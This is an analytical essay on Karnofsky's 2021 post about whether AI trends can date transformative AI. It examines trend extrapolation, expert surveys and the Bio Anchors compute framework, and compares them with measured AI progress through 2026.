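# Karnofsky on whether AI trends can show that transformative AI is near

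## What does Karnofsky's post claim, and what kind of forecast does it want?

*Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* is a blog post about how to forecast the arrival of AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky published it on his blog, Cold Takes, on 24 August 2021. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. The post belongs to his "Most Important Century" series, which argues that the twenty-first century may be the most important in human history, largely because of AI. Several posts in the series are about when such AI will exist. In the previous post, Karnofsky asked how strong the evidence for a date has to be. In this one, he asked what kind of evidence could yield a date at all. In the next, he presented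 the forecast he found most informative, a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that he calls Bio Anchors.

### The event and the probabilities

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He had used the term before the series, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), to mean AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The series concentrates on one kind, which he named PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of specialised systems that together can do everything in research that used to require a person.

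Karnofsky forecasts a more than 10% chance that something close enough to PASTA to qualify as transformative AI will exist by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060, and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, the post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky compared his own probabilities with an Open Philanthropy estimate that uses almost no information about AI itself. It estimates what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build general AI, how much they had put into it, and that they had not yet succeeded. The best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky described these as lower than his own figures but not much lower. That is fair for 2036 but understates the difference for the later dates. Going from 13% to 50% by 2060 means multiplying the odds by almost seven, and going from 20% to two thirds by 2100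 means multiplying them by eight. Economic history does not close the gap either. In a comment on that post, Karnofsky said that economic trends alone would leave him at perhaps 5–10% for an explosion of growth this century, and that analysis specific to AI was his main reason for going higher. Most of the forecast therefore depends on finding something about AI that can be projected forward.

### The argument

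Karnofsky starts by explaining why transformative AI is harder to forecast than more familiar events. The forecast reaches decades ahead, while a weather forecast reaches days. Election forecasters have hundreds of polls and a record of how well past polls did, but nobody has comparable data for transformative AI. Karnofsky considers extending a long-running trend one of the better ways to forecast anything, and a forecaster can do this to estimate when the world population will reach 10 billion. However, he cannot find a suitable trend to extend for transformative AI.

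The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. Something like PASTA is possible, and it will come eventually if society and computing keep advancing. Human brains are numerous and seem to need no particular rare materials, so people should at some point be able to replicate the key parts of what brains do.
2. PASTA may not feel as though it is "on the way" until shortly before it arrives.
3. No measure of the "transformativeness" of AI, or of how strange the world has become, rises steadily year by year, so nobody can extend such a curve to a date.
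4. People have nonetheless foreseen unfamiliar futures by following some related quantity that they could measure.
5. A forecaster should therefore look for underlying indicators that change regularly enough to predict, such as the size and cost of AI models, and argue that transformative AI becomes likely once they reach a certain point.

The first premise supports the claim that something like PASTA is possible, but not a date for its arrival. Brains are evidence that ordinary matter can do science, but not that the computing industry is on course to match them at a price anyone would pay. Karnofsky acknowledges this limit, describing the method as a way to guess the timing if one already thinks that something like PASTA is inevitable. A reader who doubts the first premise, or who expects society to halt the advance, can accept everything else without accepting the date.

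The second premise rests on Karnofsky's view that AI does not gain abilities in the order people do, so how impressive a system seems is a poor guide to how near PASTA is. If the premise holds, the absence of visible signs in 2021 was only weak evidence that PASTA was far off. The premise is not evidence that PASTA was near, so Karnofsky needs the last two steps to argue for that.

### Heating water and the other analogies

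Karnofsky illustrates the method with a pan of water. The water shows no signs of bubbling, but its temperature has risen from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit (21° to 66° Celsius), and it will bubble at 212° (100° Celsius). It has therefore covered 80 of the 142 degrees, or 56% of the way. If the first 80 degrees took four minutes and the heating stays steady, the other 62 will take about three. The calculation needs an indicator (temperature), a trend (20 degrees a minute) and a threshold (212°).

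AI's inputs tend to grow exponentially. If an indicator now stands at *x*, doubles every *d* years, and has a threshold of *X*, the event is *d* × log₂(*X*/*x*) years away. If the threshold is off by a factor of a thousand, the date shifts by about ten doublings, which is ten years if the indicator doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two. A rough threshold can therefore still narrow the range of dates, but the formula can't give a date without one.

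Karnofsky adds three real cases: COVID-19 in January 2020, global warming, and the death of the sun. Not all of them have the same structure as the pan-of-water example.

| Case | Measurable indicator | Regular trend | Known threshold or causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating water | Temperature | Yes, while the heat stays on | Yes, the boiling point |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Reported infections | Fast exponential growth, until people react | Partly: infections fill hospitals, but governments decide on closures |
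| Climate | Greenhouse gas emissions | Predictable in part, since policy can change it | Yes, a causal link from physics, with no single threshold |
| Death of the sun | The sun's remaining fuel | Yes, over billions of years | Yes, from the theory of stars |
| AI in 2021 | Size and cost of models | Growth that a forecaster could try to project | No |

COVID-19 is the example closest to his purpose, because the early signs were so slight. In January 2020 there were few cases, fewer deaths and no general sense of emergency, but case counts were growing exponentially. Someone who knew that a share of the infected would need a hospital bed, and that beds were limited, could predict that hospitals would overflow. School and office closures were harder to predict, because they depended on government decisions. The example also involves some hindsight, since Karnofsky picked an outbreak that did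 become a pandemic. A fair test of the method would also count outbreaks whose early growth didn't last.

He returned to the comparison in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on his blog as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He suggested that the present might be like early January for COVID, when people did not know enough to be sure but knew enough "to be highly alert". This use of the analogy is more modest and better supported, because rapid growth in something that might end in upheaval is a reason to pay attention even when nobody can predict the year.

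Karnofsky's point about the climate is that the visible trend misleads. Someone who projected only the recent rise in temperature would expect a much milder 2100 than climatologists do, because climatologists predict temperature from emissions. They can use a causal law that links the indicator to the outcome instead of a threshold like a boiling point. The sun example is hardly trend extrapolation at all, since the sun shows no trend toward cold or dark at present and astronomers get their date from a theory of how stars burn.

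In each case, people knew about the last step from a source other than the trend. They had boiled water before and lived through epidemics, and they had physics for the atmosphere and billions of other stars to compare with the sun. There was no similar source for AI in 2021. Anyone could measure the size and cost of models, and researchers could show that larger models did better at many tasks, but nobody had seen a system automate science, and no established theory gave the size at which one would. Karnofsky wrote that "ideally" he could find the right factors and then argue for the point at which they matter, but that work had not yet been done. Bio Anchors replaces the missing threshold with an estimate of how much computing a brain-like system would need. Karnofsky claimed limited precision even for this, titling a November 2021 post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing,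 AI timelines*.

The analogies establish the fourth premise, that an unfamiliar future can be foreseeable while daily life looks normal, but they cannot show whether AI is like the pan of water in this respect.

### Whether AI capabilities count as an indicator

Karnofsky is not quite consistent about which trends he wants to use. In the post's opening summary, he hopes to forecast from trends in "key underlying facts about the world", such as AI capabilities and model size. A few lines later, he says it is unreliable to look for trends in how "impressive" or "capable" AI systems are. When he restates his plan in the body, he mentions only the size and cost of models.

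Loose drafting may be the whole explanation, but the two statements can also be read as consistent. Karnofsky argues at length against a chart whose vertical axis represents somebody's impression of AI, because he sees no way to define that axis that experts would not fiercely dispute. That objection would not apply to a capability measured in a fixed unit, by a procedure others could repeat, so such a measure could serve as an underlying indicator alongside model size.

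A measured capability trend would still face Karnofsky's other complaint, that AI progress may not "trend" in the way people expect. A score can rise smoothly for years on tasks that turn out to have little to do with research. So on this reading, a trend in capability or model size needs both a well-defined axis and a reason to think that some value on it corresponds to PASTA. In the post, whether a trend comes with such a reason matters more than whether it concerns inputs or abilities.

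### Whether anyone could check the forecast

A commenter on the post raised a more basic problem, that the event is too vague for anyone to forecast when it will happen. The commenter applied a standard associated with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of predictions and wants them stated so that people can later agree on whether they came true. A "qualitatively different future" fails that standard because many things could count as one.

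The reader thinks the comparison with the Industrial Revolution does not fix the definition of transformative AI. Between about 1760 and 1840, the world economy almost tripled and the United States began to emerge as a power. Between 1940 and 2020, the economy grew roughly thirtyfold, the Soviet Union fell, China rose, and countries built institutions such as the United Nations. Software was necessary for that growth. One could therefore argue that existing software has already set off a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, and that transformative AI has already arrived.

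The comparison is clever, but it measures total growth, and what set the Industrial Revolution apart was a change in the growth rate. Threefold growth over eighty years is about 1.4% a year and thirtyfold is about 4.3%, so the later period easily had more total growth. *Historical economic growth trends*, from AI Impacts, finds that growth today is radically faster, even in proportional terms, than it was before that revolution. Open Philanthropy puts growth since 1900 at about 3% a year and describes the recent pace as fairly steady. The computer age brought a great deal of growth without a comparable change in the rate. Still, the definition doesn't mention rates, so the reader was entitled to compare totals.

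The reader acknowledged that transformative AI can be defined by growth rates, as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a version that statisticians could check. It counts growth as explosive if world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash. The reader objects that growth definitions leave out too much. AI could take control of the future even if the economy grew by only 1% a year for 150 years, reaching about four and a half times its present size.

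The reader made a similar complaint about PASTA, whose definition doesn't specify how much it must speed up science. The reader expected automation to advance slowly, at familiar rates of growth, perhaps taking years to go from 90% to 99% of scientific work. Karnofsky had been more specific in the burden-of-proof post, where he wrote that PASTA would imply much faster economic growth, possibly 100% a year or more. But that growth can't also be the test of whether PASTA has arrived, because then his prediction would be true by definition.

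Karnofsky replied that he agreed "transformative AI" was too vague a concept to ask superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, to forecast. He still thought the term referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to refer to it. On PASTA, he believed that some degree of automation would make science advance faster than it ever has, though he did not regard this as self-evident or tightly proven by the series. The reader answered that superforecasters were irrelevant, and asked why, if the concept does not allow a forecast that people can resolve, Karnofsky had attached "more than 10%" and "by 2036" to it and had not warned readers at the outset.

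The reader is right on that narrow question, and Karnofsky's reply does not really answer the objection. Nobody could score his percentages without first agreeing on definitions. How much this matters depends on what the numbers are for. A grant-maker deciding whether to fund work on AI risk now or in thirty years can use a rough probability of a rough event, and would gain little from a precise forecast of something less important. The vagueness is a bigger problem for someone who wants to check in 2036 whether Karnofsky was well calibrated. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* adds a complication for both of them. One year's AI might be capable of setting off a transition that only begins with the next year's AI. The date then depends on how fast the world adopts the technology as well as on what it can do, and a curve of model size does not measure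 adoption.

The vagueness also affects the method. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which a particular event becomes likely, so a forecaster cannot set one without first defining the event. PASTA is much better for this purpose than Karnofsky's other term, since it describes what a system can do and not how the world reacts. Even so, going from AI that does 90% of research work to AI that does 99% could take many doublings of computing power, and "essentially all" does not specify exactly where the cutoff falls between 99% and 100%.

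## Why not extrapolate how impressive AI seems, or ask AI researchers?

Without a threshold, a forecaster could still judge how capable AI systems seem each year and extend the trend to the level of a human scientist. Karnofsky thinks this method, impressiveness extrapolation, would work if AI advanced in what he calls a "polite" way. AI systems would first pass a fourth-grade science exam, meant for children of nine or ten, then pass the fifth-grade exam, earn a PhD, publish a paper and finally do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. If these steps came at regular intervals over decades, people could predict long in advance when a full AI scientist would arrive. Karnofsky thinks some people casually imagine another polite order, in which AI takes over the work of truck drivers and assembly-line workers, then teachers and IT support, then doctors and lawyers, and then scientists.

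Karnofsky doubts that we can rely on either how impressive AI seems or what AI researchers predict. In 1997 computers played chess better than any human, but in 2013 programmers were still being challenged to write software that could tell photos of dogs from photos of cats. AI might progress by matching the hardest intellectual tasks of insects, then of mice, monkeys and humans, in which case it might not match a fourth-grader until the very end. Or it might first do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten. Karnofsky expected that order to be confusing too, although METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since built a measure based on task length. If we didn't know how children usually turn out, we couldn't tell from watching someone from birth to age eight that they were a third of the way to being able to make an important scientific discovery.

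The chess example is weaker than it looks because the sixteen-year gap compares two technologies. Chess programs of the 1990s mostly searched through possible moves, while the image recognisers that later succeeded were neural networks trained on pictures. A single technology might still improve in a more regular order. The example of the child is better, because people predict what an eight-year-old will be able to do at thirty from having seen other children grow up, and they have only one history of AI to learn from.

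### How the school ladder fared

Mathematics has since provided a fair test of the school ladder. In 2021 the best AI model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of questions from school mathematics contests. By June 2023 the figure was 69.6%, as Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported. OpenAI's GPT-4 had by then scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with questions from high-school to postgraduate level. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

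AI then began to contribute to research. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematicians were also using it in their ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

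In mathematics, AI did roughly follow the expected order, from school contests to the olympiad to research, but it didn't take decades. It went from scoring 6.9% on school contest problems to apparently solving a Millennium Prize problem in about five years. The earlier stages also largely overlapped, since GPT-4 did well on high-school and postgraduate questions at the same time. A forecaster who expected this progression in 2021 could have got the order right and still been wrong about the timing by decades.

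The predicted order in which AI would automate jobs has been less accurate. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment, so it reached the top of mathematics before it replaced drivers or teachers on a large scale. Mathematics is also a favourable case for AI because computers can check the answers automatically, which they cannot do for much of the work that PASTA would have to automate.

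### What disagreement between insiders shows

Karnofsky also objects that AI researchers disagree about how impressive a given system is. He had often seen one friend in the field call a new result huge while another called it a minor advance. He quotes Bio Anchors, which describes two views of the AI systems of 2020, each held by some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Researchers who expected transformative AI soon pointed out that these systems could see about as well as people, understand text and win at almost all strategy games. They thought that larger models, trained on a wider range of economically useful problems, might be enough within a decade or two. Researchers who expected it much later replied that the systems needed far more data than people do, could not apply what they learned in a slightly different setting, and showed little logical or causal reasoning. They thought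 several major breakthroughs were still missing.

Because of such disputes, Karnofsky thinks people could not agree on the vertical axis for a chart of impressiveness. His evidence for the disputes is anecdotal, drawn from conversations with friends and the views of a grant-maker's advisers, with no count of how many people held each view. There is now better evidence of disagreement about forecasts. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run a panel of AI experts and other forecasters called LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or help to solve one, at 60%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quartile stood at 81% and the bottom quartile at 30%. Across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the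 variation in the forecasts. These results confirm that insiders disagree about the future, but they do not measure how impressive insiders find present systems.

If two researchers give opposite accounts of the same system, one of them may still be right, but it is hard for everyone else to know which. The two readings in Bio Anchors hardly conflict on the facts, since a system can win at strategy games and also need enormous amounts of data. The advisers disagreed about which facts mattered for transformative AI, so their dispute was about the missing threshold. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes a related argument about the wider debate. It traces the debate to non-technical assumptions, such as those about how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology and whether its progress keeps a steady course. If the paper is right, knowing more about neural networks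 would not settle the debate.

The complaint that AI systems lack logical reasoning has since become harder to defend, and the bet on scale has done well, although Todd also credits reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. The complaint about data has held up longer. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the forecasters still named data efficiency as a plausible limitation of current methods. Some insiders' impressions were therefore informative in 2020, but forecasters at the time had no agreed way to identify which ones.

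### Asking hundreds of researchers

Averaging many opinions might cancel out individual errors. Karnofsky thought the best attempt at this was a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a probability of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, close to Karnofsky's own figures for transformative AI.

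However, Grace's team also put related questions to randomly chosen subsets of the researchers. One subset's median forecast for when machines would be able to do every occupation was about 2138, and another's for when they would be able to do AI research was about 2104. Both dates are later than the median for high-level machine intelligence, which was 2061. This is inconsistent, because high-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and such machines could already do every occupation, including AI research. Karnofsky inferred that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions".

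A commenter on Karnofsky's post at first could not see the contradiction, because Karnofsky had expanded the abbreviation HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", and a machine at human level might still leave plenty of work for people. The survey's term was "high-level machine intelligence", and its definition covers all work. Karnofsky corrected the post. The commenter agreed with his conclusion but suggested dropping the figure for AI research, which came from a separate question about individual milestones.

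The median of 2104 for automating AI research is worth keeping, because automated AI research is closer to PASTA than high-level machine intelligence is. High-level machine intelligence includes every job in the economy, so its median of 2061 would suggest an earlier date for PASTA, but the 2104 median suggests a much later one. Whether the survey's results fit Karnofsky's view depends on which question is used. He described the survey as consistent with his probabilities but potentially not very informative, and the second description is safer.

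Shallow thought is also not the only possible explanation. Different people answered the different questions, so the medians show that wording can move the answer by decades, not that any one researcher contradicted himself. The gap between "every task" and "every occupation" persisted when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, the second time with almost eight times as many researchers as in 2017. This persistence probably has less to do with careless individuals than with what people picture when they read each question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that answers in the 2023 survey also depended heavily on whether researchers gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

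The problem remains even when forecasters put in a lot of effort. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated their forecasts in teams, with rewards for accuracy and good reasoning. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar describes a follow-up survey of the participants. The median AI expert gave a 15% chance that world output would, by 2070, exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. The median for the same event by 2100 was 5%, but the probability by 2100 cannot be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, but its respondents had just spent months on such questions.

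| Who answered | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers (published 2017) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| | Machines can do every occupation | 2138 |
| | Machines can do AI research | 2104 |
| 738 AI researchers (2022) | Every task | 2060 |
| | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2,778 AI researchers (2023) | Every task | 2047 |
| | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Tournament participants (2022) | One AI system passes four set tests | Superforecasters 2060, experts 2046 |
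| LEAP (April–May 2026) | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |

The newest row's median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians from separate questions, but the result is close to the 2017 survey's date for a harder milestone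 that included physical work.

Other forecasters expect something comparable within months. In November 2026, the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is narrower than LEAP's AGI and closer to PASTA. The different definitions explain part of the gap between the forecasts, but they can hardly explain all of it, because it is more than twenty years.

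Survey results can also be misreported. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario itself, which is a different quantity. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

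### Forecasts against results

No one can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In August 2021, the month of Karnofsky's post, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a dataset his group had released. The forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by their optimism, and someone had told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were too far beyond AI's abilities. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%. The forecasting site Metaculus recorded a best score of 94.8% by 1 January 2025 for its question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021).

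The forecasters did underestimate progress, but they had some excuse. The website limited how wide a range they could enter, and the prizes were small. They also overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognisers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, predicting 70.4% for June 2022 when the result was 66.6%.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave the eventual MATH result a probability of 9.3%, and AI experts gave it 21.4%. For an olympiad gold by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The experts were still clearly more accurate than the superforecasters. After his first round, Steinhardt had thought experts were worse than generalists, but he was judging them by informal hallway conversations. He changed his mind after seeing formal predictions with money attached, though he warned that experts willing to register a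 forecast may be better than the rest. His experience supports Karnofsky's distrust of casual impressions more than a distrust of experts.

Researchers continued to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The panel's newer forecasts also look too low. In spring 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

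Todd found that over the past 18 months, the leaders of AI companies forecast AI progress more accurately than experts, who did better than superforecasters and the public. The leaders were only a little too optimistic, since events they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. This is evidence that some insiders' impressions are informative, including those of people with a product to sell. But it covers a short period in which progress sped up, and a habitual optimist would look accurate in any such period.

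Todd's explanation of his own errors shows that a forecaster can misjudge distances along the vertical axis even when everyone agrees on what it measures. He had treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, but on the curve that progress was following, it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Everyone agreed on how to mark the MATH problems, yet a low score still looked like a long way to go.

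Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat simple trend extrapolation across the 38 questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of this result to questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that did not happen, so it supports Karnofsky's preferred method less than it appears to. Extrapolating from the few MATH scores available in 2021 would not have led anyone to predict a score of 50% within a year.

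We also can't tell whose long-term forecasts to trust from their short-term accuracy. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly reports that people who expected powerful AI soon predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it much later.

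## Does a computing trend with a brain-based threshold do better?

Bio Anchors is an attempt to supply the threshold that Karnofsky's post lacked. Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra shared a draft in a 2020 post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had worked mostly on the framework's structure.

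### How the method produces a date

Current AI systems are neural networks trained by attempting a task a huge number of times and adjusting along the way. This training takes a lot of computing power, which costs money. Cotra asked what it would cost to train a model the size of a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky explains the calculation roughly as follows.

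1. Estimate the size of the model. Cotra took an estimate of how much computing a human brain does and multiplied it by about ten, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.
2. Estimate how much training it needs. Longer tasks cost more to practise. A million attempts at an hour-long task take about 3,600 times as much computing as a million attempts at a one-second task.
3. Project how quickly hardware will get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computing needed, and how much AI companies will spend.
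4. Find the year in which the computing a company can afford matches what the training needs.

Suppose training the model takes *R* operations with 2020 algorithms. A company can train it once *S* × *H* × *A* reaches *R*, where *S* is the number of dollars the company spends, *H* is the number of operations each dollar buys, and *A* is how many times as efficient algorithms have become since 2020. That product is effective compute, the measure that Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson used in a later Open Philanthropy report.

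In 2021, the most demanding version of this training would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that companies might eventually spend $1 trillion or more on training large models. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still have to cut the cost by a factor of about a million.

Technical reviewers disagreed most about the length of the tasks. Writing an essay takes hours, but a model can learn to write a good next sentence and repeat the process. Nobody knew whether scientific research also breaks down into short steps, so Cotra used several possible requirements and weighted them by how plausible she found them. A commenter on AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes her medians. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about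 10²³ operations to train, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement, in operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing a brain does while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 10⁵ |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, tasks of seconds | 10³¹ | 10⁸ |
| Genome | Model with a size set by the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
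| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, tasks of intermediate length | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 10¹⁵ |

Another anchor, the evolution anchor, counts all the computing animals did over the history of life. Cotra's weighted combination of the anchors puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

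Karnofsky acknowledged that the method is less trustworthy than his COVID-19 example because it is less simple and direct. It needs many uncertain assumptions and has little history behind it. A hospital can count its beds, whereas Cotra's medians for the equivalent quantity, shown in the table, range from 10²⁸ to 10³⁸.

### Objections and the reply about bounds

Yudkowsky attacked the method in a dialogue published in late 2021. He argued that the amount of computing a brain uses tells us little about how much an AI would need, because an AI may use computing in a completely different way. He also expected new methods to overtake the estimate. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and no trend in a single resource would have revealed the change. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably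 find better ones before then.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had not assumed current methods would produce transformative AI. By the time somebody can afford the expensive route, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. This is a good answer to the point about new methods, but it concedes a lot, because an upper limit can't show that transformative AI is far away.

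It also requires the expensive route to work. Yudkowsky doubted it would. He guessed that the exact GPT design, enlarged to brain size and trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went much further, but they aren't a clean test of his guess because developers also changed how they trained them and let them compute for longer before answering.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had a different objection, that Bio Anchors was a complicated wrapper around the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noticed that Cotra had said she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and that she based that forecast mainly on one paper about image recognition. Alexander quotes him as complaining that "she spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks he was wrong to put so much weight on hardware prices but right that the date could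 depend on one or two rough guesses.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of Bio Anchors, Cotra's framework, that he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous training run, and he expected obstacles other than computing, such as finding suitable data and ways to practise the key tasks. A commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* had compared the framework to a climate model, because someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a trend for data instead. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because climate models are meant to include every major factor, while Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He used it for "bounding, not pinpointing", to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

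| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Karnofsky's limits depend on different evidence. He would have been surprised by a world without transformative AI in 2060, because by then companies should be able to afford absurdly large training runs. If computing grows faster than Cotra expected, that argument gets stronger. His upper limit of 50% for 2036 depended partly on computing still being scarce, which would probably keep training on long tasks too expensive. Faster growth weakens that argument, so this limit was the most exposed to an error in Cotra's trends.

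### Where the forecast went wrong

Alexander found such an error when he compared the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson with a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used measurements from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing. But they had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3.0. Alexander reports that effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the 3.6 they had expected.

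The figure of 3.6 needs checking, because Alexander uses it both for the total yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the measured growth in raw computing. He combines the latter with a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency to get the measured total of 10.7. Both uses could be correct. If algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, an expected total of 3.6 implies that Cotra and Davidson forecast raw computing to grow 2.8 times. But Crox writes that effective compute grew about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model, against a measured rate of about 12. Alexander may have copied the number for raw computing into the wrong place. If so, the forecasters' error was larger than he says.

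The effect on dates depends on how many doublings remain and how long each one takes. Alexander puts the distance at twelve factors of ten, or about 40 doublings. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations, that would reach 10³⁵, slightly above the medium-horizon anchor.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Source of the rate | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Davidson's model, according to Crox | 30.2 |
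| 3.6 times | Expected, according to Alexander | 21.6 |
| 10.7 times | Measured, according to Alexander | 11.7 |
| 12 times | Measured, according to Crox | 11.1 |

Counting from 2020, Alexander's two rates give dates of about 2042 and 2032. The 2032 date is close to many current forecasts, and both are well before Cotra's median. She expected growth to slow down. For the medium-horizon anchor, for example, she capped the reduction in the requirement from better algorithms at about a factor of 1,000 by 2100. At the measured rate of a threefold improvement per year, algorithms would reach that cap in 6.3 years, or by about the end of 2026. Her cap on the total improvement may therefore have mattered as much as her estimate of the annual rate.

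Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computing six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet had, and the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on anything transformative. According to Alexander, later research found that progress had instead been slower on easy tasks like this one, where people had already found most of the improvements, than at the frontier.

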